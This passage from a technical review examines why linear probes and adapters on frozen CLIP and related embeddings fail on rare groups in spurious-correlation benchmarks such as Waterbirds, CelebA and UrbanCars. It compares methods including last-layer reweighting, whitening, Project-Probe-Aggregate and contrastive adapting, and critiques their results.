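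Kirichenko and colleagues based their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), on this. Deng and colleagues included DFR in their comparison of distances. To fit the new last layer, Kirichenko and colleagues ran logistic regression on each of ten balanced sets from the validation data and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because the balanced sets were small compared with the number of features.

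Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the method assumes that ordinary training already learns good features, so only their weights need adjusting.

The gain seems to come from better-balanced data rather than from retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the data used to train the network and in the held-out data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. On Waterbirds and the text dataset CivilComments, worst-group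 accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a network trained entirely at the same ratio. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, so equal groups are not always best.

These networks had all been fine-tuned on the benchmark data, so they don't show whether frozen foundation model embeddings hold the necessary information. Zhang and Ré applied DFR to frozen CLIP embeddings, but guessed each image's group by whether zero-shot classification got it right. With ResNet-50, the version that discards surplus images reached 63.9% on Waterbirds and 76.9% on CelebA. On Living-17 it reached only 46.7%, below the ordinary probe. This is unsurprising because the data were already balanced, so discarding images only left the probe with fewer.

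Zhu and colleagues gave DFR the true group labels. On frozen ResNet-50 embeddings, its worst-group accuracy was 73.2% on Waterbirds and 80.0% on CelebA. On ViT-L/14 embeddings it was 89.7% and 85.6%, compared with 65.9% and 28.3% for an ordinary probe. The frozen embeddings therefore also held the information needed to classify every group, but ordinary training on skewed data failed to use it.

### Why a skewed training set favours the attribute

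Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain the failure by the amount of variance in each direction. Suppose the embeddings x are centred, so that they average to zero, and the classes are y = ±1. A linear probe is usually logistic regression with a small penalty on the squared length of its weights w. If some linear classifier gets every training image right, then as the penalty shrinks to zero the probe's direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier:

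minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i

In other words, this classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 for its own class.

The next step is to rewrite the problem so that every direction has the same variance. The covariance matrix of the embeddings has perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the data along eₖ. The whitened coordinates of an image, and the corresponding weights, are

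zₖ = (eₖ · x) / √λₖ

vₖ = √λₖ (eₖ · w)

The square roots cancel in the score but not in the length of the weights:

w · x = Σ vₖ zₖ

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

Each zₖ has variance 1, so vₖ measures how much the score depends on direction k. The penalty for that dependence is vₖ² divided by the embeddings' variance along that direction.

Suppose two directions are uncorrelated, with an eigenvalue of 25 for the attribute and 1 for the class. Using the attribute at strength v = 1 requires a squared weight of 1/25 = 0.04, while using the class at the same strength requires 1/1 = 1, which is 25 times as large. In the original coordinates, the attribute typically takes values around ±5, so a weight of 0.2 is enough to produce scores of ±1, and 0.2² = 0.04.

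If an attribute shifts embeddings by +β or −β along some direction, and both values are equally common, it adds β² to the variance along that direction. Doubling the distance between groups can therefore make the attribute up to four times easier for a classifier to use. The advantage depends on the attribute's variance relative to that of the class, so this account predicts little advantage for the background on UrbanCars, where background and class shift the CLIP embedding by similar amounts.

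A classifier that used only the spurious attribute would misclassify the rare training images, but the max-margin classifier has to classify them correctly. It can do so by memorising them, using features specific to each image. Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 synthetic examples. The class feature is near ±1 and the spurious feature is near ±5, and their signs agree in 90% of examples. Each example also has up to about 2,000 noise features, whose squares add up to about 400 on average.

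In a rough calculation, classifying by the spurious feature alone requires a squared weight norm of 0.04 but leaves about 100 rare examples with a score of −1. Raising each of them to +1 by fitting its own noise adds 2²/400 = 0.01, if the noise in different examples is at right angles. The total is then about 1.04, almost the same as the squared norm of about 1 needed to use the class feature alone. With only 50 rare examples, the total would be 0.54, well below that of the class feature. The solution with the smallest norm mixes these strategies, but the memorised part is useless on new data.

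The experimental results were consistent with this. On test data where the two features agreed only half the time, the ordinary probe failed once it had enough noise features to memorise the rare examples. A probe trained on whitened data had nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and remained far better than the ordinary probe beyond that point.

### What whitening can and can't remove

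Whitening replaces the penalty vₖ²/λₖ with vₖ², so high variance no longer lowers a direction's penalty. It requires no group labels or knowledge of the attribute, but it does not remove the correlation between attribute and class.

Holstege and colleagues derive how much the classifier still relies on each feature when there are more noise features than examples. Let ρ be the correlation between class and attribute, σ² the variance of the noise in both features, and ζ = 1 + σ². As the dataset grows, the contributions to the score approach

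class: (ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

attribute: ρσ² / (ζ² − ρ²)

The contributions no longer depend on the attribute's scale. In the experiment, ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, so the class feature contributes 0.97 and the attribute 0.02, which gives rare examples an average margin of 0.95. If σ is 1, the same formulas give 0.40 and 0.24, and the margin falls to 0.17. When the class feature is noisy, the attribute provides extra information about the training labels, so a classifier has reason to use it even when its scale gives it no advantage. Balancing the groups removes that reason by bringing ρ to zero.

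The benchmark results are mixed. On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Rescaling each coordinate separately to variance 1, a common preprocessing step, gave worst-group accuracy 23.6 points lower than whitening did. Rescaling leaves the coordinates correlated, so the eigenvalues stay unequal. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but on MultiNLI the difference was not statistically significant.

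On MultiNLI, whitening made the new classifier rely less on high-variance directions, as intended, but performance on the worst group did not improve. The spurious attribute in this dataset is the presence of negation words such as "never". Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not correspond to high-variance features and may be needed to judge what a sentence implies. Whitening helps when the shortcut is a high-variance direction, but there is no guarantee that it will be.

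They also added whitening to three existing methods. The first is DFR, and the second gives extra weight to images that are difficult for the original network. The third, *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), removes a coordinate if its median activation is higher on misclassified images of a class than on correctly classified ones. Whitening improved the first two methods on Waterbirds. On the other datasets it made no significant difference, except for a loss of 0.8 points with NeuronTune on MultiNLI.

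DFR's gain on Waterbirds comes from an unusual setup. The validation set was as skewed as the training set and had only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample without repeats could have at most 52 images. The gain may be smaller where more balanced data are available.

Holstege and colleagues first fine-tuned each network on the skewed data, so none of these results comes from a foundation model's original embeddings. Whitening also helped on a fine-tuned version of DINO, but fine-tuning changes the eigenvalues, so the size of the gain on frozen CLIP or DINO embeddings is still unknown.

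The max-margin classifier may also be a poor model of real probes. Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer had not reached the max-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of training steps. The smallest margin in each held-out group predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

The eigenvalue explanation mostly survives this. With a penalty of any fixed strength τ, the probe minimises

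average logistic loss + τ Σ vₖ² / λₖ

Here too, a classifier can use high-variance directions with smaller weights, whether or not the solution is close to max-margin. Hill and colleagues undermine only the idea that a large margin on the training data explains good accuracy on a group.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Whitening changes the geometry of the embeddings, whereas Project-Probe-Aggregate keeps the geometry and adjusts for the groups. Zhu and colleagues developed this method and tested it directly on frozen CLIP embeddings. In three steps, it estimates the groups, corrects for their sizes and produces an ordinary linear classifier.

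**Project.** The method removes from each image embedding everything that lies along the class embeddings. If the rows of Z are the class embeddings, the projection is

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

A linear classifier then learns the classes from what is left. Because much of the class information is gone, it relies more on the attribute, so the images it gets wrong are likely to belong to minority groups. In the Waterbirds training set, this procedure found 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, with 44% precision. Zhang and Ré's guesses, based on zero-shot mistakes, found 26 of them, with 16% precision. The lower accuracy of these guesses may be one reason their version of DFR did worse than the one with true labels.

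A second linear classifier, the probe, predicts the guessed group instead of the class. During training only, the method adds τ ln β to each group's score, where β is the group's share of the data and τ is close to 1. This term lowers the scores of rare groups most, so the classifier learns to score them higher to compensate. At test time the term is removed, so rare groups keep the higher scores.

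The aggregation step adds the weights for a class's groups to get the weights for the class. In the additive model, the weights for waterbirds on water point towards water and those for waterbirds on land point away from it, so the attribute parts cancel in the sum and q is close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues claim that this rule is optimal for the average error over equally weighted groups, but as stated the claim holds only in special cases. The optimal rule adds up the groups' probabilities after correcting for group size, while their rule adds up the logarithms of those corrected probabilities. Suppose the corrected log scores are 3 and −3 for the two groups of class A, and 1 and 1 for those of class B. Their rule gives totals of 0 for A and 2 for B, so it predicts B. The optimal rule adds up the exponentials of the scores, which gives about 20.1 for A and 5.4 for B, so it predicts A.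 The two rules agree in the additive model if the scatter is Gaussian and the same in every group.

The empirical case doesn't depend on that proof. The table shows worst-group accuracy for several linear classifiers, all on frozen CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings:

| Classifier | True group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | No | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Projection, no size correction | No | 54.4% | 29.4% |
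| Size correction, no projection | No | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Full method | No | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Size correction with true groups | Yes | 86.8% | 91.5% |

The size correction does most of the work on Waterbirds, while CelebA needs both parts. With guessed groups the method comes within three points of the result with true ones. It isn't entirely free of group labels, since Zhu and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. It also has a cost in average accuracy, which fell from 93.5% to 88.3% on Waterbirds and from 94.7% to 92.1% on CelebA. (The figures for the ordinary probe are identical to Zhang and Ré's, so they probably aren't an independent replication.)

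### What a successful probe proves

If a linear probe does well on new images from every group, some direction in the frozen embeddings separates the classes in all groups. The table above shows this for Waterbirds and CelebA, up to accuracies of about 87% and 91%. The distances between the images were the same in every row, so low same-class similarity doesn't make linear classification impossible. The distances may still have contributed to the ordinary probe's failure by making the attribute easy to rely on.

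Such a result doesn't show that a user could find the direction without labelled data, because the class names may give a different one, as they seem to for the worst subclass of Living-17. It also doesn't show how well a probe would classify groups absent from the balanced data. For example, a probe balanced over land and water backgrounds may well fail on waterbirds in snow.

It is also weak evidence about what the pretrained model has learned. The ResNet-50 embedding has 1,024 numbers, and a probe can combine many weak cues that have little to do with birds. A comparison with a network with random weights, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on handwritten digits, helps show what pretraining contributed.

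A failed probe proves even less, because the result depends heavily on the training data and method. DFR with true groups reached 73.2% on the ResNet-50 embeddings of Waterbirds, at least 13 points below what those embeddings can support. Balancing the standard training set by discarding images would leave DFR with only about 224, while the size correction uses them all. An adapter's 70.7% on Living-17 suggests that it may also recover information that no linear probe can.

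### Where information does seem to be missing

Kirichenko and colleagues found a case where embeddings lost some of the information needed to classify every group. They used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder object below. The lower object determined the class, but in some versions of the dataset the digit matched the class in every training image. Networks trained from scratch on those versions scored 0% on the worst group. When the lower object was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer trained on balanced data still recovered the class with high accuracy. It did much worse when the lower object was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the correlation between digit and class was 99% instead of 100%, the new layer worked for the photographs too, so the information was lost only when the correlation was perfect and the lower object was much harder to classify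 than the digit.

The SimSiam networks of Hamidieh and colleagues are a less artificial case. Their Waterbirds embeddings had lost much of the information about the bird, but the networks were trained only on that small benchmark, not on web-scale data.

Among CLIP's own embeddings, those from ResNet-50 on Living-17 are the clearest candidate for lacking what is needed to classify every group. The training data are nearly balanced, yet the best worst-subclass accuracy among these methods is the adapter's 70.7%. The ordinary probe's worst-subclass accuracy was 53.3%, and its average was 90.8%. If every subclass had a true accuracy of 90.8%, the lowest of the 68 measured accuracies would typically be about 80%, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall. The same kind of probe reached a worst-subclass accuracy of 84.0% on ViT-L/14 embeddings. At least one subclass is therefore hard to classify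 from the ResNet-50 embeddings with this much training data, though a larger training set or another classifier might do better.

The remaining errors on Waterbirds are harder to interpret because, as Hill and colleagues note, the dataset contains incorrect labels. Even an ideal embedding would not allow 100% accuracy. Information missing from the ResNet-50 embeddings therefore explains at most the gap between 86.8% and 100%, and probably less.

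Networks trained on ImageNet often classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network on images whose original texture had been replaced. This raised the share of conflicting images that the network classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on those images. The gap suggests that the frozen features limited how far a new last layer could shift the classifier toward shape, although the test measures which cue the classifier follows, not how much shape information the features contain.

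Zhang and Ré expect embeddings to fall short where the task's data differ greatly from the pretraining data, in which case the model itself may need fine-tuning. Sometimes the information may be missing only from the end of the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This method requires access to the network's internals, so someone who receives only the final embedding from a commercial service can't use it.

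## Does changing the distances repair the failures?

If the distance between groups causes the failures, moving the groups of a class closer together should raise worst-group accuracy. A clean test would do this while keeping the distance between classes, the training data and the class embeddings fixed. The methods researchers have tried change several of these at once, which makes their results harder to interpret.

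### Contrastive adapting

Zhang and Ré designed contrastive adapting to act on the distances directly. It trains a two-layer adapter on frozen embeddings, using class labels for training and group labels only on the validation set, to choose settings. The procedure has five steps:

1. Predict a class for every training image without any training on the task.
2. Take an image with a wrong prediction as the anchor. On Waterbirds this might be a waterbird on land.
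3. Draw positives at random from the images of the same class with correct predictions, such as waterbirds on water.
4. Find the images of other classes that are most similar to the anchor, and draw negatives from them.
5. Train the adapter to move the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives.

With s for cosine similarity after the adapter, the loss for an anchor u is

loss(u) = −(1/P) Σₚ log [ exp(s(u, p)/τ) / ( exp(s(u, p)/τ) + Σₘ exp(s(u, m)/τ) ) ]

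where p runs over the P positives, m runs over the negatives, and the temperature τ is 0.1. Each update on this loss alternates with an update on the standard adapter's loss, which pulls images towards their class embeddings. For the standard loss, the method repeats the wrongly predicted images of each class until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones.

For Waterbirds, the predictions in step 1 come from clustering the image embeddings instead of comparing images with prompts, because clustering gave better worst-group accuracy on validation data. CelebA uses clustering too. In step 4, restricting the draw to the 4,096 nearest images of the other class has no effect on Waterbirds, because the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds.

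The table shows worst-group accuracy for two versions of CLIP:

| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot | Standard adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 60.8% | 83.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 36.1% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 36.7% | 84.6% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% |
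| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0% | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0% | 87.0% | 82.2% |

Contrastive adapting beat zero-shot classification on all nine datasets in the survey. It clearly beat the standard adapter on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, where the attribute helps predict the class, and beat it very slightly on Amazon. The standard adapter did better on the other five, including both subclass datasets and both CIFAR datasets.

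The zero-shot gap was largest on Living-17, yet a method built to bring groups together did worse there than the standard adapter, which is trained only to pull images towards their class embeddings. This is some evidence against an explanation that is supposed to cover subclasses and data sources as well, but it doesn't refute it, because the standard adapter can also bring groups together as a side effect.

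On Living-17, Zhang and Ré got slightly better results than the contrastive adapter without changing the distances between embeddings. They gave each test image the class of its most similar training image, and accuracy on the worst subclass was 64.0%, compared with 62.0% for the adapter. This rule works if a gibbon's embedding is near those of other gibbons, even if it is far from those of gorillas. On CelebA, where blond men are rare in the training data, the same rule scored 19.4% on the worst group.

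### What produces the gain

Compared with zero-shot classification, contrastive adapting adds labelled training data, a nonlinear transformation, resampling, a pull within classes and a push between them. To separate some of these, Zhang and Ré removed one loss at a time and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Loss | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
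| Class embeddings only, with resampling | 56.3% | 68.8% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 75.1% |
| Contrastive only | 60.7% | 37.8% | 23.1% | 77.7% | 82.4% |
| Both | 83.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

Resampling doesn't explain the gain on Waterbirds. With resampling but no contrastive loss, the ResNet-50 adapter scored 56.3%, below the standard adapter's 60.8%. Adding the contrastive loss raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on average across the five models. That loss combines the pull and the push in one formula, and the ablation doesn't test them separately.

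The middle row shows that arranging the images relative to each other isn't enough. The contrastive loss contains only similarities between images, so nothing in it determines which prompt a cluster of waterbirds ends up near. Trained on this loss alone, the ViT-B/32 adapter scored 23.1%, less than half the model's zero-shot accuracy of 47.0%.

On CelebA, rebalancing the data alone worked almost as well as contrastive adapting. Zhang and Ré's version of DFR, which repeats images from the smaller inferred groups and trains a linear probe on the unchanged ResNet-50 embeddings, scored 89.6% on the worst group, compared with 90.0% for contrastive adapting. Their versions of DFR did much worse on Waterbirds. However, Project-Probe-Aggregate, which trains a linear classifier on the same kind of frozen embeddings, did slightly better than contrastive adapting on both datasets. The failures on both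 datasets could therefore be repaired without changing the distances, even if changing them did help the adapter.

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, by You, Min and colleagues, describes a related method called contrastive feature recalibration, which uses class means in place of individual positives and negatives. It first trains CLIP's final projection layer in the ordinary way and collects the training images that the trained model misclassifies. It then retrains the layer to move each of these images towards the mean of its own class and away from the means of other classes. Nearly all waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on water, so the mean of the waterbird class lies almost at the centre of that group. Pulling images towards the class mean therefore acts mostly on the distance between groups, but here too the method also pushes classes apart.

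### Pushing apart and pulling together

Mertia and colleagues tested the two forces separately on UrbanCars. The method they used learns one linear map, a 768 × 768 matrix W, for frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. Learning W requires class labels but no prompts or group labels.

The method first selects two sets of image pairs using the original embeddings. The push set contains every pair of images from different classes whose similarity exceeds a threshold. On UrbanCars, these are the 986 pairs that nearly always share a background or a second object. To build the pull set, the method pairs each image with a random image from the same class whose similarity to it is below another threshold, then keeps about as many pairs as there are in the push set.

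W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the embeddings unchanged. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two images after the map, the losses are

push loss = the mean of max(0, sᵢⱼ − m_push) over the push set

pull loss = the mean of max(0, m_pull − sᵢⱼ) over the pull set

The constants m_push and m_pull are margins. A push pair stops contributing to the loss once its similarity falls to m_push, and a pull pair stops once its similarity rises to m_pull. After training W, the method fits an ordinary linear probe to the mapped embeddings.

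The next table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both the background and the object are unusual for the car. In the versions without margins, every pair contributes throughout training.

| Losses used | With margins | Without margins |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 48.39% | 58.06% |
| Pull only | 6.45% | 61.29% |
| Both | 83.87% | 79.03% |

The same probe on unmapped embeddings scored 38.71%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/62, so the worst group evidently has 62 test images, and one image changes the score by 1.6 percentage points. The figures in the table appear to come from single runs. The full method averaged 81.18% over three runs.

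With margins, pushing close pairs of different classes apart helped a little, while pulling distant pairs of the same class together made performance far worse. These results seem to show that the problem is closeness between classes rather than distance within a class. Without margins, however, pulling alone did better than pushing alone by two images.

The margins should not make that much difference at first. Every selected pair begins on the wrong side of its margin, so both versions start training with the same forces and diverge only once some pairs reach their margins. A 55-point difference between versions that use the same kind of pull suggests that the 6.45% result is specific to those settings. Mertia and colleagues don't explain the difference.

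The pull set is also a poor substitute for pairs from different groups, because few same-class pairs differ in background. Selecting pairs with low similarity should increase their share, but Mertia and colleagues still expect most of the pull set to reflect ordinary variation among images with the usual cues. Two such images of urban cars share a city background as well as a class, so pulling them together can strengthen the background signal as much as the car signal. A method without group labels can therefore make a class more compact without making its minority groups easier to classify.

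The more reliable result is that the two losses work much better together. With or without margins, the combination beat the better single loss by at least 17 points (11 images). This fits the additive model, in which a probe trained on heavily skewed data succeeds only if the classes are further apart than the groups within a class. Changing either distance can meet that condition, and the full method changes both. On the training images, mean similarity rose from 0.626 to 0.792 within classes and fell from 0.551 to 0.421 between them. Distances therefore shrank by about 25% within classes and grew by about 14% between them.

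Images that break the usual pairing were, on average, 47% of the way to the opposite class before mapping and 11% after. Mertia and colleagues measured this on the same images they used to fit the map. They don't report how similar same-class images from different groups became, which is the quantity Zhang and Ré's claim is about.

### A linear map is also a change of classifier

There is a further difficulty in reading this result as evidence about distance. For a probe with weights v on the mapped embedding Wx, the score is

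v · (Wx) = (Wᵀv) · x

The right-hand side is a linear score on the original embedding. Rescaling the mapped embedding to length 1 multiplies the score by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. If the probe also has a constant term, the equivalence is only approximate. So the repaired classifier is essentially a linear probe on the original embeddings, but one that ordinary training did not produce. The map changes which probe training produces, much as whitening does.

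In zero-shot classification, applying a linear map W to the image embeddings and comparing them with each class's prompt embedding t gives exactly the same class ranking as comparing the original image embeddings with Wᵀt. Changing the class embeddings could therefore achieve any repair that a linear map does, while leaving every distance between images unchanged.

When Mertia and colleagues compared mapped image embeddings with the original prompts, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0% to 81.18%. (Their supplement gives 66.13% for one run of what looks like the same setup.) This result is consistent with either the images or the prompts having been badly placed, because applying a linear map to the images is equivalent to changing the prompts. The equivalence doesn't apply to contrastive adapters, which are nonlinear.

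### Aligning group means

With group labels, a method can target the distance between groups directly. Deng and colleagues add their measure, the squared distance between group means within a class, to a network's training loss as a penalty. The penalty does not push classes apart, although the ordinary classification loss still separates them.

Deng and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA with ResNet-18 networks, adding it to six training methods. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on the usual skewed data. This is a better test of the embeddings than the network's original accuracy, because the new classifier receives no help from group labels. A second linear classifier tried to predict gender. Each cell gives the value without the penalty and then with it:

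| Training method | Squared distance between group means | New classifier, worst group | Gender prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.090 → 0.001 | 40.0% → 44.6% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
| LfF | 0.298 → 0.000 | 44.8% → 60.0% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| JTT | 0.037 → 0.001 | 36.5% → 42.2% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
| DFR | 0.063 → 0.001 | 42.2% → 44.4% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
| DebiAN | 0.154 → 0.001 | 45.4% → 52.6% | 92.8% → 65.2% |
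| GroupDRO | 0.074 → 0.000 | 40.7% → 64.1% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

The GroupDRO network scored 86.3% on the worst group with its original classifier but only 40.7% with a new one, about the same as an ordinarily trained network. Adding a penalty that aligns the group means raised the score with a new classifier to 64.1%. The penalty helped in all six cases, which is fairly good evidence that distance between groups contributes to the failure of probes trained on skewed data.

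The distance between means can't be the whole cause, though. It nearly disappeared in every row, yet the gains ranged from 2.2 to 23.4 points. New classifiers trained on balanced data scored about 79–84% on these networks, well above even the 64.1%.

Gender also remained predictable in most of the networks, since two groups with the same mean can still differ in other ways. The gender classifier was 72.2% accurate on the GroupDRO network, clearly above the 61% it would get by always guessing "female", since about 61% of CelebA's test images show women. For LfF, the gender classifier did no better than guessing, but the new hair classifier still got only 60.0% of the worst group right. Some of the remaining errors may come from the rarity of blond hair in the training data rather than from gender.

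The penalty also affected more than gender. In the GroupDRO network, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for predicting lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for predicting heavy makeup. Both attributes are strongly correlated with gender in CelebA. The improvement in worst-group accuracy therefore can't be credited purely to a change in distance between men and women.

The improvement also does not last if the network itself is trained again. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the skewed data, worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO was 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it. DFR kept more of its advantage, at 63.5% against 43.7%, but its results varied widely between runs.

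Deng and colleagues also tried the penalty on ImageNet, adding a watermark to half of the training images. Accuracy on watermarked test images rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 76.0%. The method works at that scale when someone has labelled the unwanted attribute.

These findings apply only partly to frozen foundation models. The penalty shaped whole networks during training for a known task, with attribute labels for the training images. Someone using CLIP's embeddings can only transform the encoder's output. The closest equivalent would be to remove the direction that joins the two group means in each class. For CelebA, this would remove two of the embedding's dimensions and make the group means in each class equal. Because this is a linear map, it could only change which probe the training finds. Deng and colleagues didn't test frozen CLIP or DINO embeddings,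 so the 23.4-point gain isn't an estimate of what a user of those models could expect.

### Penalising the classifier's use of the distance

Park and colleagues also use group means, but their method, SCER, takes account of the classifier. Following their formula for worst-group error, they add two terms to a loss that already targets the worst group:

added loss = λ₁ · (spurious alignment × spurious distance) − λ₂ · (class alignment × class distance)

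The first term penalises a classifier that follows the difference between backgrounds within a class. The second rewards one that follows the difference between classes on the same background. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way, using group labels:

| Dataset | GroupDRO, worst group | SCER, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| MetaShift | 85.6% | 86.7% |
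| Coloured digits, 80% correlation | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Coloured digits, 99% correlation | 38.7% | 56.0% |

On coloured digits with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both. The differences are small, but as on UrbanCars, the two terms raise accuracy more together than separately.

These results support the theory less than they appear to. As written, the method takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the difference between group means, so the resulting vector no longer points from one background to the other. It also averages the alignment over the classes' weight vectors, which tend to point in opposite directions when there are two classes, so their contributions would largely cancel. The accuracy gains are real, but they may not come from the mechanism in the formula.

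### Removing attributes named in text

Other methods, including RoboShot, use text to find the attribute and then remove it from the embedding. PRISM has a language model write scene descriptions in which class and attribute vary independently, then learns a projection that gives descriptions differing only in the attribute similar embeddings. PRISM-mini projects out the attribute directions without any learning. FairerCLIP has the user name the attribute, then learns transformations of the image and text embeddings that minimize their dependence on it while keeping class information.

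Sparse embedding modulation (SEM) changes only the class embeddings. It splits each one into many components and suppresses those that are no more active for the class name than for a set of neutral captions.

Mertia and colleagues ran all five methods on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings, using a high-resolution version of the model for Waterbirds. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, first for zero-shot classification and then for a linear probe. The BFFHQ column is for a training set in which 0.5% of the faces break the usual pairing.

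| Method | UrbanCars | Waterbirds | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0% / 38.7% | 39.6% / 73.7% | 37.6% / 78.0% |
| RoboShot | 0.0% / 8.1% | 41.9% / 63.6% | 2.8% / 56.0% |
| PRISM | 1.6% / 3.2% | 67.9% / 64.8% | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5% / 11.3% | 53.4% / 70.6% | 39.2% / 57.2% |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1% / 8.1% | 77.4% / 60.9% | 38.0% / 42.4% |
| SEM | 61.3% / no change | 52.3% / no change | 88.4% / no change |
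| Pair-based linear map | 81.2% / 81.2% | 82.0% / 80.0% | 88.0% / 84.0% |

Mertia and colleagues tuned the methods they compared with the linear map in the last row, but the results still come from their own runs of those methods. RoboShot's figures in particular look doubtful. On BAR, a dataset of six actions, its overall zero-shot accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 96.5% for uncorrected CLIP. A drop that large may reflect a problem with the setup.

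When there is only one spurious attribute, removing it can work well. PRISM raised zero-shot accuracy on the worst group by 28 points on Waterbirds and 50 points on BFFHQ. But on Waterbirds, all four methods that change the image embeddings improved zero-shot classification and made the probe worse.

The difference may arise because only the zero-shot predictions use the prompts. Projecting a direction out of the images has the same effect on these predictions as projecting it out of the prompts, so it can remove the background content that the class names bring with them. The probe learns from data in which the background still predicts the class, so if the text describes the background imperfectly, the probe can use whatever background information remains in the images.

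SEM is a useful comparison because it leaves the images and their distances unchanged. On UrbanCars, it raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 61.3%. *DoubleCCA* (Liu and Lu, 2024) also changed only the class embeddings, by combining CLIP's text encoder with a separate sentence encoder. This raised worst-group accuracy by 2 to 29 points across all eight combinations of four CLIP models with Waterbirds and CelebA. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, it rose from 16.1% to 44.6%. However, adding random words or characters to the prompts reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds almost to zero for two of the four models.

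### Why naming two attributes wasn't enough

On UrbanCars, the probe did far worse with RoboShot or either version of PRISM than with no correction, possibly because the language model didn't identify the attributes. It might predict that country cars appear on country roads, but it is less likely to predict the second object, which is an artefact of how Li and colleagues built the dataset.

Mertia and colleagues checked this by giving PRISM and PRISM-mini, but not RoboShot, correct descriptions of both attributes. The probe's worst-group accuracy rose from 3.2% to 17.7% with PRISM and from 11.3% to 21.0% with PRISM-mini. Wrong names were therefore part of the problem, but both results are still well below the uncorrected probe's 38.7%.

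Their explanation is that the two attributes overlap. After removing the class content that the descriptions share, they found a cosine of 0.58 between the text directions for background and object. Removing one direction then leaves about 81% of the length of the other, and a classifier can rely on what is left instead. But overlap doesn't explain why a method fails when it is given the names of both attributes, because projecting out the plane that contains the two directions removes both completely, whatever the angle between them. Overlap is a problem only if the method removes the directions imperfectly or one after the other.

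Mertia and colleagues also suggest that the projections remove information about the class, which fits the results better. With PRISM, the probe's overall accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 81.2% to 61.5%, and correct names brought it back only to 67.9%. The additive model shows how this could hurt minority groups in particular. Suppose the text direction is a mixture of the attribute and class directions:

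v = cos θ · s + sin θ · c

After projecting out v, only one direction in the plane of s and c remains, and the scores along it are

usual pairing: y (α cos θ − β sin θ)

rare pairing: y (α cos θ + β sin θ)

If β sin θ is larger than α cos θ, the usual images fall on the wrong side. A probe trained mostly on them learns to reverse the direction, so it misclassifies the rare images. With α and β about equal, as on UrbanCars, this happens when the cosine between v and the class direction is above roughly 0.7. Such a reversal would explain the worst-group accuracies of 3% and 11%, which are far below chance, but Mertia and colleagues don't report the cosine that would confirm it.

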